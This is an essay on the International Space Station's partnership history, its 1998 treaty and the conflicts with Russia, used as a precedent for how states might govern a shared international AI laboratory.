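# The International Space Station as a model for joint international AI research

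## How the station became a joint project with Russia, 1984 to 1998

The International Space Station (ISS) is a research laboratory orbiting the Earth. Five space agencies run it together: NASA for the United States, Roscosmos for Russia, the European Space Agency (ESA), Japan's JAXA and the Canadian Space Agency (CSA). It is about 109 metres long, and crews have lived aboard since 2 November 2000. In its first twenty years it hosted more than 241 people from 19 countries and at least 3,000 research projects, according to *The International Space Station at 20 offers hope and a template* (Whitman Cobb, 2020).

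Some writers on AI governance want states to share an AI laboratory as they share the station. The lab would work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or on AI safety research, the technical work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. These writers usually also cite CERN, the particle physics organisation near Geneva that European states founded by treaty in the 1950s and still fund. The station is the more interesting precedent for a lab whose members would be rivals, because its partners brought in a former enemy, while CERN's founders were mostly on good terms already. But the station did not begin as a project between rivals, and Russia joined later, on particular terms and at an unusual moment.

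### The American project and its allies

President Ronald Reagan approved a space station in 1984 as part of the Cold War competition with the Soviet Union. Its first foreign partners were U.S. allies. In September 1988 the United States signed an agreement with Japan, Canada and nine European countries acting through ESA to build Space Station Freedom.

By 1993 the project was in trouble. In the House debate of 23 June (Congressional Record, 1993), Representative David Obey said that the 1984 estimate had been about $8 billion, and that NASA now expected to spend about $57 billion building and operating the station over its life. He added that Congress's auditors had put the previous design at well over $100 billion. Another opponent, Pat Danner, counted five redesigns in nine years and said the station was supposed to be operating by 1994. These figures came from opponents and compare a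 construction estimate with lifetime costs, so the growth looks steeper than it was. Still, NASA had already spent more than $8 billion and had no station in orbit.

The allies' investment was one of the better arguments for keeping the station. Martin Hoke told the House that the partners had already spent $3.6 billion and had committed themselves to more than $8 billion, all of which would be wasted if the United States pulled out. This did not persuade opponents such as Tim Penny, who called the partners "not wildly enthusiastic" and saw no sense in spending tens of billions because others might spend a few billion.

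The amendment to cancel the station failed by one vote, 216 to 215, according to the NASA-commissioned assessment *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) and the next day's report in the Los Angeles Times (1993). The vote database Voteview lists the tally as 216 to 211 (*103rd Congress > House > Vote 253*), perhaps because it leaves out the delegates from US territories and the District of Columbia.

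Russian membership probably widened a House majority for the station that had already begun to recover. Five days after the first attempt to cancel the station failed by one vote, the House rejected a second by 220 to 196, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993). This was more than two months before the American and Russian governments agreed in principle on a joint station. The margin grew to 278 to 155 in June 1994, which AIP (1994) credited to the redesign and cost-cutting as well as the new agreement with Russia.

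### The bargain of 1993

The Russian side proposed merging the two countries' programmes. Russia had a working station, Mir, and plans for a successor that it could not easily afford. On 16 March 1993 Yuri Koptev, head of the new Russian Space Agency (the forerunner of Roscosmos), and Yuri Semenov, head of the spacecraft manufacturer Energia, wrote to NASA's administrator that a joint station could save "billions of dollars". President Bill Clinton had just ordered a cheaper design for Freedom, which his budget director had suggested cancelling.

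American officials had several reasons to listen, according to Logsdon and Millar. They expected a better station, sooner and for less money, because Russia had long experience of keeping crews in orbit. They also wanted a visible success for their policy of backing President Boris Yeltsin, who was struggling to survive politically. And they feared that unpaid rocket engineers would sell their skills abroad. US intelligence had warned since the Soviet collapse that governments seeking weapons of mass destruction might hire them. The two Russian firms with most to gain from a joint station, Energia and Khrunichev, also built military spacecraft and missile parts. Leon Fuerth, Vice President Al Gore's national security adviser and an architect of the plan, later described the arrangement as a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble".

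Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in April 1993 to cooperate more closely in space and set up a commission led by Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. A Russian contract with India then delayed this cooperation. The Russian trading company Glavkosmos had agreed to sell India's space agency two cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold fuel, and the technology to make more. The United States regarded the sale as a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among supplier states to restrict exports of missiles and their technology. Russia had not joined the regime and argued that such specialised space hardware was of little use for weapons.

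Yeltsin reportedly offered to drop the contract if the United States made up the lost revenue. The United States answered that a place in the station and access to the commercial satellite launch market were inducement enough. When neither side moved, Chernomyrdin's June visit to Washington fell through, and the United States threatened sanctions that would have shut Russian rockets out of that market. On 15 July Russia gave way, promising to abide by the MTCR and withhold the engine technology from India, though it would still deliver the engines. The next day, NASA and the Russian agency signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role.

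In early September Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the promise on missile exports, the terms for Russian entry into the launch market, and an agreement on a joint programme of human space flight in three phases. American astronauts would first work aboard Mir. The two countries would then join a Russian module to an American laboratory, and the other partners would add their hardware last.

The United States would pay Russia $400 million for the first phase and part of the second. The protocol that the two agencies signed on 16 December, reprinted in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, splits the sum into $100 million for fiscal 1994 and $300 million through 1997, subject to Congress approving the money. In return, Russia would host up to ten Space Shuttle dockings and give American astronauts a total of two years aboard Mir. By 1998 NASA had paid Russia about $800 million under several contracts,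 according to Squassoni and Smith's 2005 briefing for Congress, *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*.

Koptev defended the deal at a parliamentary hearing in Moscow by saying that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reported the remark with some bitterness. Russia later agreed to sell India seven engines without the technology, but The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that Indian space scientists claimed to have obtained the drawings from Russian colleagues anyway.

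The existing partners, Europe, Japan and Canada, had little part in shaping the plan. The United States settled it with Russia before formally telling them on 16 October. They joined the United States in inviting Russia on 6 December, and Russia accepted within two weeks. Under the new plan, the early station would depend on two Russian-built modules, one of them paid for by NASA, and an American laboratory. In January 1998, fifteen states signed the agreement that gave the enlarged partnership its legal form.

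### Did the bargain restrain missile exports?

It did so on the Indian contract, at least on paper. The larger claim was that a stake in the station would keep Russia's rocket industry away from customers such as Iran. In *Sensenbrenner Statement During House Debate on Iran Nonproliferation Act* (House Committee on Science, 2000), James Sensenbrenner, the committee's Republican chairman, said that many members had disliked turning the station into a foreign policy programme but had accepted it because of that argument.

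Events soon cast doubt on the argument. Reports appeared in 1996 that Russian organisations were giving Iran guidance and engine technology, materials, test equipment and training for ballistic missiles. A commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded in 1998 that Russian help had "greatly accelerated" the Iranian programme, and Iran first tested its medium-range Shahab-3 missile that summer. Clinton imposed sanctions on seven Russian organisations in 1998 and on three more in January 1999. NASA was paying Russia for work on the station throughout this period.

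Congress responded with the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which passed both chambers without a dissenting vote. Clinton signed it on 14 March 2000. Section 6 barred the US government from paying the Russian space agency, or any body under its control, for work connected with the station. To lift the ban, the president had to determine that Russia opposed proliferation to Iran and was making a sustained effort to prevent transfers, and that neither the agency nor any body under its control had made such a transfer for at least a year. The Act allowed narrow exceptions, including payments to avert an imminent danger to the crew and payments for one essential Russian module.

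No president made that determination in the Act's first eight years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008). Congress relaxed the ban anyway because NASA needed seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. NASA had cancelled its own crew lifeboat, and Russia's obligation to carry American astronauts for free was due to end in April 2006. Without Soyuz, Americans could have stayed on the station only while a shuttle was docked there. U.S. Congress' *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005) permitted payments until 2012, even though it cited a CIA finding that Russian entities were still supplying ballistic missile goods. In September 2008, weeks after Russia's war with Georgia, Congress extended the permission to July 2016.

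In December 2000, however, Logsdon and Millar gathered the views of ten specialists on Russia and security, most of whom thought that space cooperation had improved Russian conduct. The Russian agency had set up an export control commission and turned down a contract with Taiwan. One participant observed that hardly any of the major Russian contractors on the station had been publicly implicated in serious violations. Another saw better compliance among firms that worked on the station or on American launch ventures, while firms without such work had often looked for riskier customers. This comparison suggests that the contracts helped, but it can't isolate their effect, because firms with marketable products and Western contacts were also the most likely to win them. NASA also paid for the assessment, and one of the ten specialists had helped develop the 1993 initiative. A dissenter in the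 group thought the effect on proliferation "hardly significant", since the station could employ only a small part of the rocket workforce and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old. Logsdon and Millar concluded that the effect was considerable inside the space sector and weaker further from it, which seems about right.

Better evidence on individual scientists comes from a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, a national security analyst, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. They questioned more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. Twenty-one percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December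 2004. The share was 12 percent among grant recipients and 25 percent among the rest. Since each group made up half the sample, those two figures average 18.5 percent rather than 21, so the percentages may be based on different sets of answers. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber judged the Western programmes a success overall but warned that a fifth of the scientists remained a risk.

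A gap of 13 percentage points is large, and Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the survey's design supports only a weaker conclusion. The grants were not assigned at random, and scientists who sought out Western collaborators may have had little wish to move to North Korea in the first place. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants would have helped, since both groups wanted the money, but the reported figure combines rejected applicants with people who never applied. The survey also measured stated willingness, which may differ from what scientists would actually do, and it was paid for by the grant programme it was evaluating. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the survey researchers out of its institutes.

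None of this can be credited to the station. The survey covered grants to scientists in physics, chemistry and biology, whereas NASA paid the builders of rockets and spacecraft through agency and industrial contracts. Tikhonov (2001) surveyed a group closer to those builders, at three missile enterprises and five nuclear cities, and found conditions so poor that a significant share of the experts might sell their services. That was seven years after the NASA payments began. Some Western money also went to people it was not meant for. An audit of a separate US programme for weapons scientists found that many recipients were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons (Digges, 2008).

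### Paying a rival's AI researchers

The studies of the 1993 bargain concern rockets and weapons, not AI, so any lesson for a joint AI lab is an analogy. The first difficulty with it is money. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, so a few hundred million dollars could redirect an industry. Leading AI researchers in the United States and China face no such shortage of funding, and a salary from an international lab would tempt few of them. Compute, the specialised chips on which developers train and run models, might tempt a government that export controls keep short of it, but it would also strengthen that government's own AI programme. Logsdon and Millar's specialists had the same worry about Russia, where money for civilian spaceflight helped to sustain an industry with military uses.

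The station's founders did obtain a specific concession. Outsiders could check whether Russia had handed over the engine technology, and the United States could withhold launch licences and a place in the station until it knew. A place in a joint AI lab could serve as a similar reward if the promise in return were equally concrete, such as admitting inspectors to a named data centre. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would resemble the broader missile promise, which Russian organisations outside the station's contracts had little reason to keep. In AI, the organisations with little reason to comply would be the national and company labs that stayed out of the joint project, quite possibly the most advanced ones.

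The story of the Indian drawings suggests that know-how is harder to hold back than hardware. It can also spread without anyone changing employer. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described the training of foreign students as a growing way for weapons expertise to spread, and noted that Russia closed a course for Iranians at a St Petersburg technical university in 1998. A joint AI lab would train people by design, and they would take what they learned home.

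The threat of exclusion also weakened as the project advanced. In July 1993 the United States could still have built its station without Russia, and to join, Russia gave up a contract. By 2005 American astronauts needed Russian spacecraft, and Congress gave way. States that want a joint AI lab to enforce promises would do well to secure those promises before they depend on one another's chips, data or staff.

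## The 1998 agreement: ownership, shares, decisions and membership

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed the station's Intergovernmental Agreement on 29 January 1998. The European states act together as one partner, so the fifteen states count as five partners. The treaty text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999).

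The agreement is the top layer of three. The second layer is four memoranda of understanding, in which NASA settled shares and duties with the Russian, European and Canadian agencies and with the government of Japan. The third is implementing arrangements on working details. Each layer is subject to the one above it (Article 4). The other partners have no such memoranda with one another.

According to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, the agreement came into force on 27 March 2001, when Russia ratified it, but not until June 2005 for the European states. The database lists a British signature but no British ratification. Crews were already living aboard the station when the agreement first came into force, and the signatories had promised to follow its terms in the meantime as far as their own laws allowed.

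### Who controls which part

Under Article 5, each partner registers the elements it provides, meaning its modules and other hardware. A state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, so each partner has jurisdiction over its own elements, as well as over its own nationals anywhere aboard. The Russian space lawyer Zhukov (1999) explained in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* that the negotiators chose this arrangement over treating the station as a single space object, which one state would register on behalf of all. Zhukov noticed that this had an odd result for Europe. ESA is not a state and has no jurisdiction to exercise, so eleven national jurisdictions apply to one European laboratory.

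Under these rules, the United States owns Zarya, the first module in orbit, but Russia operates and maintains it. The Khrunichev factory built Zarya in Moscow under a subcontract to Boeing, NASA paid for it, and a Russian Proton rocket launched it on 20 November 1998, according to NASA's *Zarya Module*. NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) with the Russian agency lists Zarya among the American elements, which makes the United States the state of registry under Article 5. The same memorandum makes Russia responsible for launching, operating and maintaining the module.

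If a Japanese astronaut invents something inside Zarya, patent law treats the work as having happened in the United States (Article 21). US law therefore applies, and ownership of the invention depends on that law and on the inventor's contracts. If a Russian cosmonaut deliberately damages the module, Russia may prosecute, but the United States can ask for consultations. The United States may then bring its own case if Russia agrees, or if Russia does not promise within 90 days to refer the matter to its own authorities for prosecution (Article 22).

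If the damage is accidental, the United States bears the loss, because the partners have waived claims against one another and each other's contractors and employees (Article 16). The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property disputes, or claims by injured people or their survivors. Without the waiver, a government might hesitate to attach a cheap module to another partner's expensive one.

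Owning a module did not guarantee that it met safety requirements. In GAO's *Space Station* (2000), congressional auditors testified that Russian hardware met most of these requirements, but that Zarya and Russia's own service module still failed some important ones.

### Shares and costs

Partners earn the right to use the station by supplying hardware (Article 9). A partner with a laboratory keeps part of it and gives up the rest in return for power, cooling, robotics and other services. The shares in NASA's memorandum with Russia are as follows.

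| Partner | Space in its own laboratories | Space in other partners' laboratories | Power and other shared resources outside the Russian segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% of the European and Japanese laboratories | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | None | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | None | 8.3% |
| Canada | Has no laboratory | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese laboratories | 2.3% |
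| Russia | 100% | None | None, but it keeps the resources it provides |

Canada received a small share of every partner's laboratories except Russia's in return for its robotic arm. The percentages in the last column also determine how the four non-Russian partners divide their part of the common running costs, so partners with a larger share of use pay more. Russia pays the part that corresponds to its own elements. The memorandum split the crew's research hours equally between NASA and Russia while the crew numbered three. With a crew of seven, Russia would have the time of three people and the other partners would share the time of four.

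Russia's separate column entries reflect a division in how the station is run. Russia selects the research in its own laboratories and runs its own control centre in Moscow, which also performs some functions for the whole station. In many respects, the partners operate two stations that exchange electricity, fuel and transport.

The partners have no common budget. Each pays for its own contribution, and only as far as its legislature provides the money (Article 15). Governments promise their "best efforts" to obtain funds and must consult the others if they run short. They also try to do work for one another or barter hardware, transport or services instead of sending money abroad. ESA, for instance, supplied two connecting modules that belong to NASA in exchange for the shuttle launch of ESA's laboratory.

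This arrangement is easy to defend at home because most of the money goes to domestic industry. It is less reliable for the other partners, since a parliament can cut its country's contribution without breaking the treaty. In a joint AI project, a state could contribute chips, electricity or researchers instead of cash. But the partners would need to agree on what a month of chip time was worth, and its value would fall as newer chips arrived.

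### Decisions, secrets and departure

The United States has the lead role in managing the whole station, while each partner manages its own elements (Articles 1 and 7). A Multilateral Coordination Board of the five agencies oversees operation and use. Its members are supposed to decide by consensus, but if they can't do so in the time required, the NASA chair decides.

Two limits make this acceptable to the other partners. A partner that disputes a decision need not apply it to its own elements while consultations continue. The chair also cannot settle political questions, such as whether an outsider may use the station. The partners consult each other on those, and may agree to mediation or arbitration but can't force one another into it (Article 23).

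The procedure works best for routine scheduling questions, such as who uses the robotic arm on a given day. In a joint AI lab, some of the most important decisions would be partly political, such as whether to halt a training run or release a model that might help attackers. Under the station's rules, one partner's objection could leave such a decision unresolved indefinitely.

The agreement also requires the partners to exchange the data they need to build and operate the station, but no state has to break its own export laws to do so (Article 19). Partners normally place no restrictions on information about how modules fit together. They can mark detailed design and manufacturing data as export-controlled or proprietary, and the recipient may then use the data only for the station. Partners transfer classified material only if both sides agree.

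These rules suit a module because engineers can connect to it without knowing how to build it. Similarly, an AI lab could let outsiders send questions to a model without giving them its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But researchers who are training or modifying the model usually need much deeper access, and anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

Any state can leave the station on one year's written notice (Article 28). The partners must then try to agree on the terms of withdrawal. Only Canada has a specific duty to leave its equipment usable by the United States, with compensation if it transfers the hardware. The treaty has no matching rule for Russia, even though the early station depended on Russian modules. A departing state remains bound by the liability waiver and its duties to protect data it has received.

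### CERN's alternative

CERN is a single organisation with its own legal personality, whereas the station is a set of national contributions. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation builds and operates the accelerators and employs staff who may not take instructions from any government. Its members contribute according to national income, on a scale their council revises every three years.

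Each CERN member has one vote in the council. A simple majority settles most questions and budgets need two-thirds of the members voting, so the largest contributor can be outvoted. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. The council can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, whereas the station's partners cannot expel one another. CERN's members agreed to take unresolved disputes over the convention to the International Court of Justice unless they chose another method.

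The convention bars work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, though members may withhold their own information on security grounds. Open publication was a reasonable rule for high-energy physics because learning about a particle did not give another country a weapon, but it would be much harder to accept for a lab working on the most capable AI models.

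### An illustration: three states train one model

In a hypothetical case, meant only to compare the two legal forms, states A, B and C train an AI model together. A hosts the computing cluster and supplies most of the chips, B supplies training data, and C sends researchers.

If the states copied the station's agreement, each would keep jurisdiction over its own equipment and nationals. The station's negotiators needed such a rule because no state has territory in orbit. But A's data centre is on A's territory, where A's courts and police already have authority over everyone, including C's researchers. B could install its own racks, and the treaty could protect them from seizure, but A would still control the electricity and access to the building.

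An invention made on A's machines would count as made in A for patent purposes, even if the inventor was one of C's researchers. Ownership of the weights would be harder to settle, because the three states' chips, data and labour would all have gone into a single set. Owning a module gives a partner no automatic claim to the data that others produce there (Article 6), so the states would need a separate agreement on who could hold a copy of the weights. They could avoid the question by dividing the cluster's hours, as the station's partners divide electricity, and each training its own model. The station's rules fit that plan rather well, but the states would then be sharing only a computer.

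If the founders copied CERN, the organisation would own the cluster and employ the researchers. Its statutes and contracts could also give it the inventions and the weights. It would have whatever legal immunities A agreed to, though A could still physically take over the building. B and C could outvote A on how to use the model. CERN's publication rule might suit a lab that developed methods for testing AI systems. But if the rule also covered the weights of a dangerous model, outsiders would get the model too, so the founders would have to write a secrecy rule instead.

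Suppose B withdraws. A partner leaving the station can't both take its module home and leave it in service, but a model can be copied. If B has a copy of the weights, every partner keeps the model, and B could have made that copy the day before it gave notice. The treaty could forbid B from using the copy, just as station partners' duties on data continue after they withdraw, but A and C would struggle to find out what B was running in a closed data centre. If B has no copy, it leaves with only what its staff have learned.

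A is in a much stronger position, since it can expel the others and keep both the model and the machines. Competitors would soon overtake the model, so the cluster is the more lasting asset and the closest equivalent to a station module. States that wanted any departure to harm every member would have to spread the chips among themselves, which would be expensive and would probably slow the training.

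### New members and the case of China

The station's treaty makes it hard for new countries to join. Other ESA member states may join under Article 25, but any other country needs an amendment that every existing party accepts (Article 27). An outsider can use a partner's laboratory without joining if all the partners agree (Article 9), and countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have sent astronauts as guests. CERN also requires a unanimous vote to admit a new member, so under either model a single state can keep a rival out.

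In China's case, that state was the United States. Ronald Reagan had offered the project to "friends and allies", and the partners later made an exception for Russia but not for China. Li Xueyong, a Chinese vice-minister of science, said in 2007 that China hoped to join. American officials distrusted China's military-run space programme, and China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in January 2007.

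Congress hardened this position in April 2011. Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a clause to a spending law that barred the agency from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies and from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress has renewed the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, in later spending laws and added an exception. NASA may proceed with such an activity if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no knowing contact with officials implicated in human rights abuses.

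The clause does not restrict multilateral work. When NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference in California in 2013, Wolf himself objected that the agency had misread the law, and NASA reversed the decision. Read literally, the amendment might not forbid China from joining a multilateral station. But admitting China would require American consent, and joining two countries' hardware would be hard without direct talks between their agencies.

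A proposed rule from the White House budget office would in effect extend the restriction beyond space to all federal agencies and to scientists who receive federal funds. According to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an account of Washington Post reporting in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the rule had drawn nearly half a million public comments by August. About 88 percent of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. The rule was then due to take effect in December 2026, after a stopgap funding law had delayed it from October. It would make it even harder for Americans to take part in a lab with Chinese partners, at least where the work was bilateral and federally funded.

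### Did exclusion create a rival station?

China launched the core of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished the basic three-module structure in late 2022. A common account is that Congress shut China out of the ISS in 2011, "so it built its own" (from the headline of Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station*, 2026).

The dates don't support that version. China approved a human spaceflight programme, with a space station as its third stage, in September 1992, before Russia joined the American project and more than eighteen years before the Wolf Amendment. China's leaders approved the plan for the present station in 2010. The country's first small orbital laboratory, Tiangong-1, flew in September 2011, only five months after the amendment became law, so work on it must have started long before.

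A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Governments often cancel or shrink planned space stations, and Russia had folded its own plans into the American project. With a place on the ISS, China might have been tempted to delay Tiangong or build less of it. Exclusion removed that temptation and gave the programme's supporters a good argument for independence. But China was not short of money, as Russia had been, so it could well have joined the ISS, learned from it and built Tiangong anyway.

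That possibility is also central to the security case for keeping China out. Docking, life support and spacecraft control have military as well as civilian uses, and years of joint engineering would have taught Chinese teams a good deal about them. In 1999 a House committee concluded that American satellite companies, while investigating failed Chinese launches, had already passed on know-how that could improve Chinese missiles. The concern persists in Washington. *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), a Washington Examiner editorial, argued that China had done so for far too long and called for strict enforcement of the Wolf Amendment.

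Exclusion probably limited what China learned from NASA, but China still built a station, and the United States had less influence over it as a result. The founders of a joint AI lab that left China out would face the same trade-off, except that China already has advanced AI developers and would be unlikely to give them up even if it were admitted.

Other countries use China's Tiangong station on terms that China sets. They contribute experiments or crew members, but none of them owns a module or has a treaty right to a share of the station. In 2019 China and the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs selected nine experiments involving institutions in 17 countries, including several ISS states. In February 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts for a flight to the station. ESA astronauts trained with Chinese crews in 2017, but the agency's director general, Josef Aschbacher,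 said in January 2023 that it had neither the money nor the political approval to take part in a second station.

The ISS partners plan to retire their station around 2030. Space Daily pointed out that if no commercial replacement is ready by then, Tiangong could be the only permanently crewed station in Earth orbit. States that now have guaranteed shares of the ISS would then have to negotiate with China for a place on Tiangong, and American law would still restrict NASA from negotiating for one.

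## The partnership in operation, 1998 to 2026: conflict with Russia, cost and science

The 1998 agreement divides the station by owner, but the Russian and American segments depend on each other. Thin air at the station's altitude slows it down, so rocket engines have to push it back up from time to time. Russia's service module and the Progress cargo ships that dock with the Russian segment provide most of these reboosts. Large American solar arrays supply electricity to both segments, as SpacePolicyOnline explains in *New Russian-American Crew Arrives at ISS* (2026).

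Both sides also help control the station's attitude, the direction in which it points. Four American gyroscopes, heavy wheels spun by electric motors, hold it steady without burning fuel. When the wheels can absorb no more momentum, Russian thrusters fire to reset them. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to operate the two segments, and neither country can run the station alone.

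Americans also depended on Russia to reach the station between 2011, when NASA retired the space shuttle, and 2020, when SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying crews. During those nine years, the only seats were on Soyuz. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from just over $20 million in the mid-2000s to about $90 million. Crew Dragon ended this dependence, but seats remained expensive. Wall (2026), in *NASA awards SpaceX $946 million for 3 more astronaut missions*, reported an order that works out at about $79 million per seat, with four seats on each flight.

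NASA now relies heavily on a single company, SpaceX, instead. Boeing's Starliner, the intended second American vehicle, will not carry a crew before 2028, according to Smith's *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (2026). The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) warned that if SpaceX's rocket were grounded, the United States would again need its partners to carry cargo and crew.

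The station's need for Russian engines has weakened less. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised its orbit in 2022, and SpaceX's cargo Dragon has done so since late 2024. But neither fully replaces the Russian thrusters and fuel tanks, and the auditors still described the station's propulsion as reliant on Russia.

### Crimea, Ukraine and the threats to leave

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. On 2 April NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government, including visits, meetings and emails, but exempted the station. It had little choice, since every American astronaut was travelling on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, who was under American sanctions, suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline. In May he said Russia would refuse to keep the station going after 2020. Nine months later Roscosmos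 said it would stay until about 2024.

Dependence protected the station in 2014, but it also gave NASA a strong argument for paying American companies to build an alternative to Russia's Soyuz. One of these spacecraft, Crew Dragon, was already carrying astronauts to the station when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, responded to new sanctions by asking who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe. In July Roscosmos published pictures of cosmonauts on the station with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist territories in Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked Russia for using the station to support the war.

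On 15 July 2022 President Vladimir Putin dismissed Rogozin, and the same day NASA announced a seat exchange with Roscosmos. Each agency would carry some of the other's crew members without payment, so that both countries would still have someone aboard if one type of spacecraft was grounded. Eleven days later Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Russia never gave the year's notice that the treaty requires, and in April 2023 it committed to staying through 2028.

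Because of the exchange, a fault in a Russian spacecraft soon became a problem for both NASA and Roscosmos. In December 2022 a Soyuz docked at the station lost its coolant, leaving two cosmonauts and the American Frank Rubio without a safe ride home. Roscosmos sent up an empty replacement. While the crew waited for it, NASA moved Rubio's seat liner into a Crew Dragon in case they had to evacuate.

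### The 2026 agreement

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, attended a launch at Baikonur, Kazakhstan, in July 2026, the first NASA chief to do so since 2018. He met Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, who announced that the two agencies would operate the station together through 2030 and keep exchanging seats. Europe and Japan had agreed to that date in 2022 and Canada in 2023. NASA issued no statement but told SpacePolicyOnline that Bakanov's "account is correct", according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

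The two sides did not sign a document, and Bakanov could not say when they would, the Russian military television channel Zvezda reported in *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). The seat exchange agreement also covers a shorter period than the announcement implied. NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel, said in August that the agencies usually renew it for 12 to 18 months at a time, according to RT's *NASA намерено продлить соглашение о перекрёстных полётах с «Роскосмосом»* (2026). Still, the flights continue, and Summerall's *Astronauts' stay on station extend as relief crew's launch delayed* (2026) lists the cosmonaut Sergey Teteryatnikov in the next NASA crew.

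The United States may want the station for longer than Russia has promised. On 4 March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a bill requiring NASA to operate it until 2032, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). A House committee had passed a significantly different NASA bill a month earlier, and the Senate version was still pending in July. But the office of Russia's first deputy prime minister said the two countries had worked out a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). If the Senate bill became law, NASA would have to negotiate with Russia again.

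### A leak that the partners can't agree about

Air has been leaking since September 2019 through cracks in a small tunnel between Russia's service module and a docking port. In 2021, American auditors recommended that NASA deal with the risk before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA agreed that the work was essential but not that it had to come before the extension, according to the audit summary on SpaceRef. The United States announced the extension to 2030 at the end of 2021.

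NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how dangerous the leaking tunnel is. In November 2024, Bob Cabana, the chair of NASA's station advisory committee, said that NASA feared a catastrophic failure of the tunnel, while Roscosmos did not consider that realistic, according to Space.com's *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years*. The agencies had also not agreed on what leak rate would be too high. Closing the tunnel permanently would leave the station with one fewer cargo port and make it burn more fuel to hold its position.

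On 5 June 2026 the disagreement became urgent. Roscosmos found that the leak was growing and prepared to cut away a bracket to inspect a possible source. NASA thought this might weaken the structure and ordered five of the seven people aboard into the docked Crew Dragon, ready to leave, while two cosmonauts stayed behind to do the work. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026) reports that Roscosmos then postponed the work and used sealant instead. Less than six weeks later the two agencies agreed to continue to 2030.

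Russia owns the tunnel and decides how to repair it. NASA can argue, close a hatch or move its crew. A joint AI lab built from national data centres would have a similar problem if one state thought another's security was poor. The worried state could disconnect from the other's computers, but that would not recover model weights already stolen.

### The projects that ended

The invasion ended other scientific partnerships with Russia. ESA and Roscosmos had planned to launch ExoMars, a European rover that would drill for traces of life on Mars, in September 2022. Russia was supplying the rocket and the landing platform. ESA suspended the joint mission in March 2022 and ended the cooperation that July, though the rover was essentially ready. ESA now plans to launch the rover in 2028 with a European-built lander and American help. An earlier ExoMars orbiter carrying Russian instruments kept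 operating around Mars.

CERN took longer to end its cooperation with Russia. Russia was an observer there rather than a member, but hundreds of scientists from its institutes worked on the experiments. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and later decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Russian scientists employed by institutes outside Russia could stay, and CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow.

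How quickly a break would do harm seems to matter more to a partnership's survival than how much each side contributes. The station was already in orbit with people inside, and a sudden separation could have endangered them and left a 420-tonne structure without proper control. Mutual dependence explains well why the station partnership survived while CERN's cooperation with Russia ended, since CERN could run its accelerators without Russia, with some loss of money and expertise. It explains ExoMars less well, because ESA cancelled that partnership even though its rover could not reach Mars without Russian hardware. The rover could wait in storage while engineers built another lander.

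Politics may also explain part of the difference. European governments controlled the decisions at ESA and CERN and had a war on their own continent, but ESA had no power to expel Russia from the station. Russia also had reason to stay, because it had not launched a replacement and its cosmonauts would have had no station of their own. The United States had no successor ready either. The cases are too few and too different to determine how much of the outcome engineering explains. I put most weight on the combination of an immediate danger and the lack of an alternative.

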